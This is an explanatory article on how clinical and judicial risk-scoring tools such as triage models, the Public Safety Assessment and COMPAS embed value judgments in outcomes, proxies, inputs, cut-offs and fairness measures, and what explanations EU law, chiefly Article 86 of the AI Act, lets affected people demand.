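# Explaining the ethical reasoning of clinical and judicial AI decision-support tools to the people they affect

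## What are these tools, and who is affected by them?

A decision-support tool is software that gives a score, a ranking or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Hospitals use them to work out which patients a doctor should see first, which patients on a ward are getting worse and who should get the next donated organ. Courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again before trial, and parole boards use them to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The affected person is the patient, defendant or prisoner whom the decision concerns.

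The designers of a tool have to decide which outcome to predict, which facts about a person may count, and how much risk is enough to act on. Those are partly ethical questions, and a patient or defendant may well want to know how the designers answered them. What an explanation could convey depends on how a tool gets from a person's data to a decision.

### A patient in an emergency department

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) studied three US emergency departments. When a 70-year-old woman arrives at one of them by ambulance, short of breath, the hospital records her age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems. A machine-learned model, which is a formula that a computer has fitted to the records of past patients, uses those entries to estimate three probabilities: that she will die in hospital or need intensive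 care, that she will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit her.

The software compares the first two probabilities with cut-offs, and if either is high enough it recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent on a five-level scale. Otherwise, the probability of admission determines a level from 3 to 5. Suppose (the figures are invented) that her chance of dying or needing intensive care is 12% and the cut-off for level 2 is 10%. The software recommends level 2, and staff see level 2 patients at once. If the hospital had set the cut-off at 15%, the software could have recommended level 3, where waits tend to be longer.

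The nurse receives the recommendation and a plain-language explanation within seconds, and can assign a different level. After the three departments introduced the tool, the share of visits at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may account for some of the shift, and several authors work for Danaher Diagnostics and Radiometer. Still, it suggests that nurses sorted many patients differently when they had the tool.

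### A defendant at a bail hearing

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a point score for US courts. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. The point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) are public, so anyone can use them to score a case. One example is a man of 22 who is under arrest on a non-violent charge, has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and missed one hearing in the past two years.

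| Fact about the defendant | Points: missed hearing | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 | – | 2 | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result after conversion | 4 on a scale of 1–6 | 5 on a scale of 1–6 | no "violence flag" |

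Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, that the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. The point tables don't show what percentage of people with a 5 are arrested again, so a judge who wants that figure has to look elsewhere.

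A score of 5 leads to a recommendation only after the local court system has written a Release Conditions Matrix. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* describes this matrix as a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release, so two counties can treat the same score differently.

Virginia uses another instrument. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system across the United States, most of them in Virginia. A pretrial officer there adds up points to get a risk level, and a decision table combines that level with the type of charge to produce a recommendation to release or detain. The officer may override the recommendation by giving the court written reasons, and then the judge decides. At least two people, the officer and the judge, can therefore depart from the tool's recommendation, but only the judge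 does so in open court.

### Point scores, machine-learned scores and language models

The term "AI" covers very different kinds of tools. According to *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, an overview of applications in healthcare epidemiology, most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level set of rules that leaves much to staff judgement and puts more than half of US patients in level 3. The tool that Levin and colleagues studied and KATE AI both use machine learning to help with the same task. TechTarget, a trade publication, reported that UMass Memorial Health was extending KATE AI to more emergency departments after a pilot in two.

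Hospitals use early warning scores to flag ward patients who may soon need intensive care. Staff across NHS England use NEWS2, a points-based score that experts designed from clinical experience. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out that NEWS2 uses vital signs but not age, frailty or laboratory results. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six early warning scores on the records of 362,926 hospital stays. They measured the probability that each score ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not, where random guessing would give 0.5. eCART, which was built with machine learning, came first with 0.895 (at least one author is affiliated with AgileMD, the company that sells it). But NEWS, the simple predecessor of NEWS2, reached 0.829 and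 beat the AI-based Epic Deterioration Index, at 0.808, so using machine learning does not guarantee a better score.

Organ allocation scores differ from both, because they rank people on a waiting list against each other: one candidate's gain in rank is another's loss. From 2005 to 2023 the US lung score was a published formula, which Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, set out:

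LAS = 100 × (PTAUC − 2 × WLAUC + 730) / 1095

PTAUC is the number of days a candidate can expect to live in the first year after a transplant, and WLAUC is the number of days they can expect to live in the next year without one. Statistical models estimate both numbers, and the rest of the formula comes from transplant policy. A composite score with more components replaced this formula in 2023. In the United Kingdom, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* has used a Transplant Benefit Score to match livers to adults nationally since 2018. Patients who rank high are offered a liver, but the transplant centre can decline it.

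Most court tools use older methods. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi classify the PSA and the LSI-R, a widely used sentencing and probation instrument, as actuarial scores, which add up weighted facts. COMPAS, the best-known commercial tool, seems to work in much the same way, but its vendor has published little documentation and researchers have had to reconstruct it. The review identifies only one deployed machine-learned system, which belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board. An earlier review found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools on the measure that Edelson and colleagues used, well below the better hospital scores.

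The newest of these tools are language models, which answer a clinician's typed question in prose. *OpenEvidence errs safe side structured test triage recommendations* tested OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that retrieves medical sources before answering, on 960 variants of 60 written cases rather than on real patients. Of the 449 answers to clear-cut cases that contained a recommendation, 71.3% matched the clinicians' standard and 12.5% rated the case as less urgent than that standard. In legal work, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list summarising documents and evaluating evidence among the adopted or proposed uses of language processing and related methods. A judge who asks a chatbot about a case is also using a decision-support tool, but one with no defined outcome and no cut-off that anyone could inspect. The model will also generate reasons for its answer, but these may not be a faithful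 explanation, meaning one that identifies what actually produced the output.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Research on explainable AI distinguishes between a tool's users and the people its output affects. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to a tool for intensive care coordinators. The tool predicts how much longer each patient will need to stay, to help the coordinator choose whom to move out when the unit is full and new patients need beds. The coordinator wants to know whether to believe the prediction, but the patient it affects has other questions.

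An explanation mainly helps the decision-maker check the tool's output. It can reveal a mistyped blood pressure, or show that the model lacked information the nurse can easily see.

The affected person may only want to understand a decision, but often they want to contest it, and basic information can be enough for that. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) oblige courts to print the results for all nine factors, and the three scores, on every assessment report. This matters because, under the same organization's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), the assessor may use only official records, not what the defendant says, and records can conflict. In one of the manual's examples, a person's jail file implies an age of 21, while another file implies 31 and shows adult arrests going back ten years. Using the wrong date of birth would add two points to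 the new-arrest total. A defendant or lawyer who can read the age entry can catch the mistake without any statistics.

Consent is mostly an issue in hospitals, because courts do not ask defendants to agree to bail rulings, but defendants can decline the interview that Virginia's instrument requires. Pretrial officers told Riley that some jail staff offered the interview without explaining its purpose, and a public defender told her that courts hold a note of non-cooperation against the client. Defendants deciding under these conditions are hardly making an informed choice.

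### Kinds of explanation

The defendant of 22 could get three quite different answers to the question "why a 5?"

A feature attribution divides his score among the inputs: "Of your seven points, three come from the pending charge, two from your age, one from your conviction and one from the missed hearing." This division is exact for a point score, because the score is a sum. A machine-learned model needs an extra method. The triage tool in Levin and colleagues' study uses Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is the average amount it shifts the prediction, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. The tool then turns these values into sentences for the nurse.

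A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the result, such as "Had you been 23 when police arrested you, your score would have been 4." Without the pending charge, the defendant's new-arrest score would drop from 5 to 3, but his missed-hearing score would stay at 4 because three points and four points both convert to a score of 4.

A justification gives reasons for accepting the tool's goals, inputs or cut-offs: "We count age because it makes the prediction more accurate, and we think that gain outweighs the unfairness of counting something you cannot change." This example is invented, but it shows how a justification should let a defendant dispute each part of the reasoning. British patient groups have asked for something of this sort. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) recommends that the liver scheme's calculation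 be peer reviewed and open to patients. It also recommends that the scheme review the weight it gives to a recipient's age, a request that a list of one patient's points would not answer.

### Measuring deference

Deference is how far a decision-maker moves towards the tool's output. Researchers can measure it in several ways, which can give very different results for the same person.

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the tool's recommendation. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person then adopts the tool's recommendation. For example, a judge might record a first view in 100 hearings before seeing the recommendation. In 70 hearings, that view matches the recommendation and the judge keeps it. In the other 30, the judge switches 6 times. The agreement rate is 76%, which could suggest heavy deference, but the switching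 rate is only 20% (6 of 30). Court records normally show only the final decision, so studies of real courtrooms often have to rely on the agreement rate.

For numerical estimates there is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a judge first estimates the chance of a missed hearing at 30%, sees a tool's estimate of 60%, and settles on 40%, the weight of advice is (40 − 30) / (60 − 30), or one third. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the judge's first estimate equals the tool's.

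None of these numbers measures how well the judge decided. Suppose that in the 30 disagreements the tool was right 18 times and wrong 12 times. A judge whose 6 switches were all among the 18 used the tool sensibly but too cautiously, while one whose 6 switches were all among the 12 made six good decisions worse, yet both have a switching rate of 20%. Following a tool when it is wrong is called over-reliance. Appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, is a better target than more or less deference overall.

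It is also harder to measure. In Edelson and colleagues' data, only 9.5% of NEWS scores of 5 or more were followed within 24 hours by death on the ward or a transfer to intensive care, and nearly half of the scores recorded in the 24 hours before such an event were below 5. A nurse who expected one of these events after every alert would be wrong about nine times in ten. Checking on the patient may still be sensible, since it takes little time. At a bail hearing, if the judge jails the defendant, nobody learns whether the prediction was right, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing. A judge may also accept the prediction but reject the recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges also weigh deterrence and retribution, which no estimate of risk covers.

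### In what sense a score has "ethical reasoning"

Statistical tools produce scores by arithmetic, without deliberation. The PSA adds a handful of whole numbers, and eCART does a much longer calculation. Neither calculation includes a judgment about whether detaining a 22-year-old man is fair.

The people who built or adopted the tool did the reasoning earlier, and its numbers reflect their conclusions. In the old lung formula, one fewer expected day of life on the waiting list raised a candidate's score twice as much as one more expected day after the transplant. That weighting reflects a view about urgency and benefit, two aims that can be hard to achieve together, as *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* observes. According to HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the newer score gives each aim 23.61% of the available points but counts survival after the transplant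 over five years instead of one. It also reserves almost 19% of the weight for candidates who joined the list before the age of 18. HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* states that this weight reflects the high value the policy places on children's access to transplants.

That guide is unusually frank, though it names the value without arguing for it. Explaining the ethical reasoning behind a score means reporting what the people behind it decided and why. A cut-off on a triage screen is as much one of these decisions as the weight for children. Sometimes nobody wrote down the reasons, so an affected person can get only the number.

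## Where do value judgments enter a risk score?

The people behind a risk score have to choose an outcome to predict, data that can stand in for that outcome, inputs, a cut-off and a measure of fairness. Data alone cannot settle any of these choices. The first two are the hardest to spot in a finished tool, because every later step builds on them.

### The outcome

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose who gets one. Ideally the places would go to the patients the programme helps most, but nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with and without it. As Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest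 needs will benefit most, and developers try to predict need. That choice matters because a very ill patient whom extra nursing cannot help ranks high on need but low on benefit.

Courts also have to choose what a risk score should predict. Defendants in Broward County, Florida, get at least three COMPAS scores before trial: for reoffending, for violence and for failing to appear. According to the vendor's guide, quoted in the news organisation ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), the first score predicts any new misdemeanour or felony within two years, so a shoplifting charge counts the same as an armed robbery charge. In ProPublica's data, 46% of defendants had a new arrest of any kind within two years, but in a slightly smaller sample only 16% had one for a violent crime, so defendants look far more dangerous under the broader definition. The two-year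 window is also a choice. Broward mainly uses the scores to decide whom to hold before trial, and a trial may be over long before two years have passed. None of the three scores estimates how jail would affect the defendant's job or family.

### The data that stand in for the outcome

Hospital records have no entry for "need", so the developers of the tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used cost instead. Their software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the cost of their care the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualify for the programme automatically, and the software prompts doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th.

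The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large academic hospital, and compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Tests of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Differences in spending explained the gap. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, perhaps because they had more trouble getting care or less reason to trust it. A tool that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

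To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but a hospital could not achieve it just by changing what the software predicts. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. However, the highest-risk group accounted for a smaller share of all spending under the chronic-condition model (12.1%) than under the total-cost model (16.5%).

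Recorded illness is also a stand-in for actual illness, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. Still, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. When it then predicted a combined index of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients with the same score fell by 84%.

Court records have a similar gap, because many offences never come to light. Developers use arrests as a substitute for offences, but police do not arrest all offenders at the same rate. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences. Many researchers therefore trust arrests for violent crime more. Fogliato and colleagues tested whether that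 trust is justified, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, and most were simple assaults.

Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for robbery (36% against 19%) and small for rape (27% against 25%). So for assault and robbery, the bias seems to be the opposite of the one critics of court tools usually fear, although the data leave out unreported crimes. Much of the gap came from geography. Police made arrests in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in the Nashville area, and within each place the rates for Black and White offenders were similar. Suppose two men, one in each place, both have a 40% chance of committing an assault. At those arrest rates, their chances of a new arrest are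 about 10% and 22%, so a tool that predicts arrests accurately would score the Nashville man as about twice the risk.

### The inputs

Leaving race out of the inputs does not remove its influence. The care-management tool did not use race, and neither does COMPAS, according to *Fairness in machine learning* (2020). *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes a parole tool whose designers drop ethnic origin but keep the number of previous offences, which can reflect past racial bias in policing and plea bargaining. The designers must either discard every input affected by such bias, which may leave little to predict with, or keep some of the bias. Kusner and Loftus recommend measuring the bias by modelling how it got into the data, but they add that data alone usually cannot show which causal model is right, so the designers still have to rely on assumptions.

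An input can be accurate and predictive and still be objectionable. COMPAS draws on 137 questions, and ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that its maker, Northpointe, said the formula includes education and whether the defendant has a job. A defendant might accept that unemployed people have more arrests and still think it wrong for a court to hold unemployment against him. Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret, which became an issue in the Wisconsin case State v. Loomis. In Europe, there is a comparable dispute over the inputs to OxRec, a tool for predicting reoffending.

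Leaving out an input can also be unfair. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high COMPAS score had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it, so a judge who read "high risk" the same way for everyone would have overestimated the danger from women. With the separate test, a man could get a higher score than a woman with an identical record. The county had to accept one of these results, and it could not use statistics to determine which was fairer.

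### The cut-off

Suppose a judge must decide whether to detain a defendant whose chance of reoffending is p. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, which here means detaining someone who would not have reoffended. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative, which means releasing someone who does reoffend. Detention is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Release is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Detention has the lower expected cost when

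(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the rule for when to act:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The cut-off depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20. If it is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 0.10. We can also work backwards from any existing cut-off to the ratio it implies, even if the people who chose it never thought in those terms.

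In an invented example, a tool scores 1,000 defendants, and its probabilities are exactly right. It gives 100 of them a 30% chance of reoffending, 200 a 15% chance and 700 a 5% chance. If the court released everyone, 95 would reoffend.

| Cut-off | Detained | Detained but would not have reoffended | Released and reoffend | Total cost if a false negative counts 4 times | Total cost if it counts 9 times |
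|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100 | 70 | 65 | 330 | 655 |
| 0.10 | 300 | 240 | 35 | 380 | 555 |

Each needless detention adds 1 to the total harm. Lowering the cut-off from 0.20 to 0.10 puts another 200 people in jail. Thirty of them would have reoffended and 170 would not have, so the court detains between five and six people needlessly for each reoffender it stops. Whether that is worth it depends on how one weighs a crime against time in jail. A better model could change how many people fall on each side of a cut-off, but people would still have to decide how many needless detentions are acceptable.

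Estimates of how much worse a false negative is than a false positive vary widely. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates for criminal justice that range from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad. Under the formula, those ratios correspond to cut-offs of about 28% and 6%. The 200 defendants with a 15% risk would go home under the first cut-off and to jail under the second.

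The derivation makes the simplifying assumptions that correct decisions do no harm, that detention prevents the offence, and that all errors of one kind are equally bad. The last assumption is the least plausible, because failing to prevent a stabbing is worse than failing to prevent a theft, and a month in jail does more damage to a single parent than to someone without dependants. A county that writes a release matrix for the Public Safety Assessment can allow for some of these differences by setting stricter or looser conditions for particular charges, but it is still weighing the two kinds of error against each other.

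Patients ranked in the top 3% qualified for the care-management programme, whatever their absolute level of need, presumably because places were limited. The budget determines that limit, so whoever sets the budget also decides how many ill patients to leave out.

### The fairness measure

A single cut-off can produce different kinds of error in different groups. ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later arrests. Scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated 5 and above as a flag, because Northpointe's guide indicates that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. These are its counts for defendants with two years of follow-up, with the rates that follow from them:

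| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (p): share of all defendants with a new arrest | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): share of flagged defendants with a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False positive rate (FPR): share flagged among those with no new arrest | 44.8% | 23.5% |
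| False negative rate (FNR): share not flagged among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica's accusation rests on the last two rows. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been flagged. Among those who were arrested again, White defendants were more likely to have received a low score, and almost half of them had. Differences in criminal record explain only part of this. Chouldechova calculated that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. The moral complaint is that a person who is not going to reoffend should not face a greater risk of wrongful detention because of race.

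Northpointe replied that ProPublica had applied the wrong test. A judge at a bail hearing does not know who will reoffend and has only the score to go on, so a score should mean the same thing whoever the defendant is. COMPAS did well by that standard. The PPV row shows that 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged White defendants were arrested again. Chouldechova calls this property predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica found that COMPAS also had a related property, calibration, which requires each individual score to correspond to the same chance of reoffending in both groups. The reply also has moral weight, because a court that required a higher score to detain Black defendants would release some of them at a level of risk at which it jailed White defendants.

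Some critics also argued that 5 was too low a threshold for flagging people. Chouldechova found that the error rates still differed widely when only scores of 8 and above were flagged. However, Northpointe's standard counts against Broward's use of COMPAS on women, because a high score did not mean the same thing for women as for men.

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers because they divided the same counts differently. ProPublica started from what defendants went on to do and asked how many had been flagged, while Northpointe started from the flag and asked what defendants went on to do. Chouldechova showed how the four rates in the table constrain each other:

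FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, giving pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate. In Broward, the right-hand side is 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448 for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for White defendants, and both results match the table.

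Suppose Northpointe had equalised two of the rates, with a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups. With the same base rates, the false positive rate would be 46% for Black defendants and 28% for White defendants. The term p/(1 − p) differs between the groups, so if the other terms on the right are equal, the false positive rate has to differ. The exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, since its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. No real tool comes close to that, so when base rates differ, at least one of the three measures has to differ too.

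This result weakens both sides' strongest claims, because unequal error rates alone do not prove that Northpointe built a bad tool, and equal predictive value does not mean that the tool's mistakes fall equally on both groups. The county still has to choose which inequality to accept, and every option has a drawback. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the White rate, at the PPV observed for White defendants, would mean missing around 70% of the Black defendants who go on to be arrested again, instead of 28%. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group, but then two defendants with the same score could be treated differently because of race.

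The harm can also be measured in sentence length. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which flagged defendants get the longest sentence in a range and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences is the length of the range multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With a range of zero to 12 months (an invented figure) and the Broward rates, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than White defendants who do not reoffend.

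Public opinion is little help in choosing between the two measures. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people preferred bail algorithms with equal false positive rates, which favours ProPublica's measure. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people preferred predictive parity when sensitive characteristics were involved, which favours Northpointe's. In Lima and colleagues' own bail experiment, participants of all races liked an algorithm that treated everyone the same regardless of group. Participants from racial minorities gave equally high ratings to an algorithm that was more likely to recommend release for members of historically disadvantaged groups, but those from the majority rated it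 as badly as one that favoured the privileged. Separate cut-offs for each race would probably divide people in the same way.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica assembled its data inflated the overall share of defendants with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's charge still holds. But putting the corrected base rate and the original overall error rates into the identity lowers the PPV from 61% to about 52%, which means that nearly half of the flagged defendants had no new arrest. Every number in the dispute is also based on arrests, so the tool might look more or less fair if offences could be counted instead.

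### Can modellers leave the value judgments to others?

Philosophers discuss choices like the cut-off as problems of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. Labelling a defendant "high risk" fits his description well, because the cut-off sets how much evidence is enough and depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

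Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let the people who act on it make the value judgments. For a court tool, the modeller would report a 15% risk and a judge or legislature would set the cut-off. This is an attractive proposal, because elected officials have a better claim than a software company to decide how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime. It would also change present practice, because the Public Safety Assessment gives judges a number from 1 to 6 without a percentage, and the triage tool in the first section applies its cut-offs before the nurse sees anything.

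Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. Reporting a 15% risk means accepting that the risk is 15%, and someone had to judge the model good enough to support that. A modeller can partly answer this objection by reporting a range. But the modeller must also choose which outcome to predict, and that raises a harder problem. The care-management tool's cost forecasts were about as accurate for Black patients as for White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The developers could have followed Jeffrey's advice by setting no cut-off, reporting only these forecasts and leaving every decision to the hospital. Even then, Black and White patients with the same forecast would not have been equally ill, and a hospital that ranked patients by forecast would still have passed over sicker Black patients.

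Modellers could leave more of the decision to the hospital. They could label the number "expected cost next year" instead of "risk" and put a forecast of illness beside it, so that the hospital could see it had a choice. This would be a real improvement, but the hospital could still choose only among the outcomes that someone had decided to model, using data that someone had decided to trust. The choice of inputs also matters, because the same woman can have two different and equally well-calibrated probabilities of a new arrest, depending on whether the model takes her sex into account.

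People who use a score do not necessarily correct for the choices behind it. The doctors who considered patients for the programme had information from the patients' medical records as well as the score. The patients who were enrolled were 19.2% Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this figure would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted illness in each band had been picked.

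## What can people in Europe demand to be told?

In the European Union, three laws can give a patient or defendant a right to information about a decision-support tool. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most uses of personal data, including in hospitals. The Law Enforcement Directive covers the personal data that police, prosecutors and other criminal justice bodies use in their work. None of the rights in these laws mentions cut-offs, so it is open to interpretation whether someone can learn where a cut-off is set, let alone why.

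### Who can ask under the AI Act, and whom

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a right to an explanation of individual decisions. Under the text in force since July 2026, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for one if an organisation has made a decision about them based on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That last condition depends on the person's own view, so a patient does not have to prove harm before asking.

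The request goes to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so a patient would ask the hospital and not have to pursue a software company. But a hospital that bought its tool may not know why the developers chose a particular outcome or default cut-off.

Article 86 is also worded as if the deployer makes the decision. That is usually true in a hospital, but in a criminal case a probation service may run the tool and write the advice, and then a judge who has never used the software decides. Either body could deny that it owes an explanation, the probation service because it made no decision and the court because it deployed no system. A court might close this gap by treating the advice as a decision in its own right, but Article 86 does not require that.

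### Which tools Article 86 covers

Annex III is a closed list of sensitive uses. Point 5(d) includes emergency patient triage, and point 6(d) includes tools that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give as examples of the latter a tool that helps probation officers advise on parole and a score that criminal courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The draft also states that human involvement has no effect on whether a use falls within Annex III, so a court could not avoid the high-risk rules by pointing out that a judge makes the final decision. The Commission may still change this guidance. It plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software.

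Article 86 covers only some of the medical systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, or because it belongs to a product that needs safety approval under one of the laws listed in Annex I, which include the law on medical devices. Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III. Software that checks X-rays for signs of cancer is normally high-risk only as a medical device, so the patient has no right to an explanation under Article 86, even when a lot depends on the result.

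Even some triage tools may not be covered. The Commission's example under point 5(d) is a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making any clinical assessment or diagnosis. If a triage tool is a medical device and meets the conditions of Article 6(1), the draft classifies it under Annex I instead of Annex III. The US triage tool in the first section estimates from vital signs and medical problems whether a patient will die or need intensive care, so it seems closer to a medical device than the Commission's example is. A patient in Europe could argue that Article 86 still applies because triage is a use listed in Annex III, whichever route made the tool high-risk. The hospital could answer that Article 86 does not apply because the tool was classified under Annex I. If the hospital is right, patients have a weaker claim to an explanation when a triage tool makes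 a clinical assessment than when it does not, which is hard to justify.

The Commission also says point 5(d) does not cover a system that estimates healing time to help a hospital manage its beds. On that reading, point 5(d) would probably not cover the intensive care tool in the first section either, even though its prediction of how much longer patients will need to stay can affect which patient has to leave the unit.

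### When the right starts

The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the regulation postponed the main high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It did not change the wording of Article 86.

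Article 86 belongs to the Act's chapter on monitoring and remedies, while the postponed obligations belong to the chapter on high-risk systems. A patient could therefore argue that the right to an explanation began in August 2026 with the rest of the Act. The hospital could reply that the right exists only for high-risk systems, and that the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The hospital's argument seems stronger, because without those rules the law has not settled which systems the right covers. Until a court decides otherwise, people cannot count on getting an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027.

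The wait may be longer for tools already in use. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act applies to high-risk systems in service before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private hospital that leaves an old triage tool unchanged might never have to explain it under Article 86. Public authorities have a separate deadline, which was 2 August 2030 before the Omnibus, and Mondaq considers it unclear whether that date has moved.

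### What the deployer has to explain

The deployer must give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's "main elements". The role presumably includes what the system produced, who saw it and at what stage, and whether the decision-maker followed it. The main elements are the considerations that settled the case, which may include much more than the system's score.

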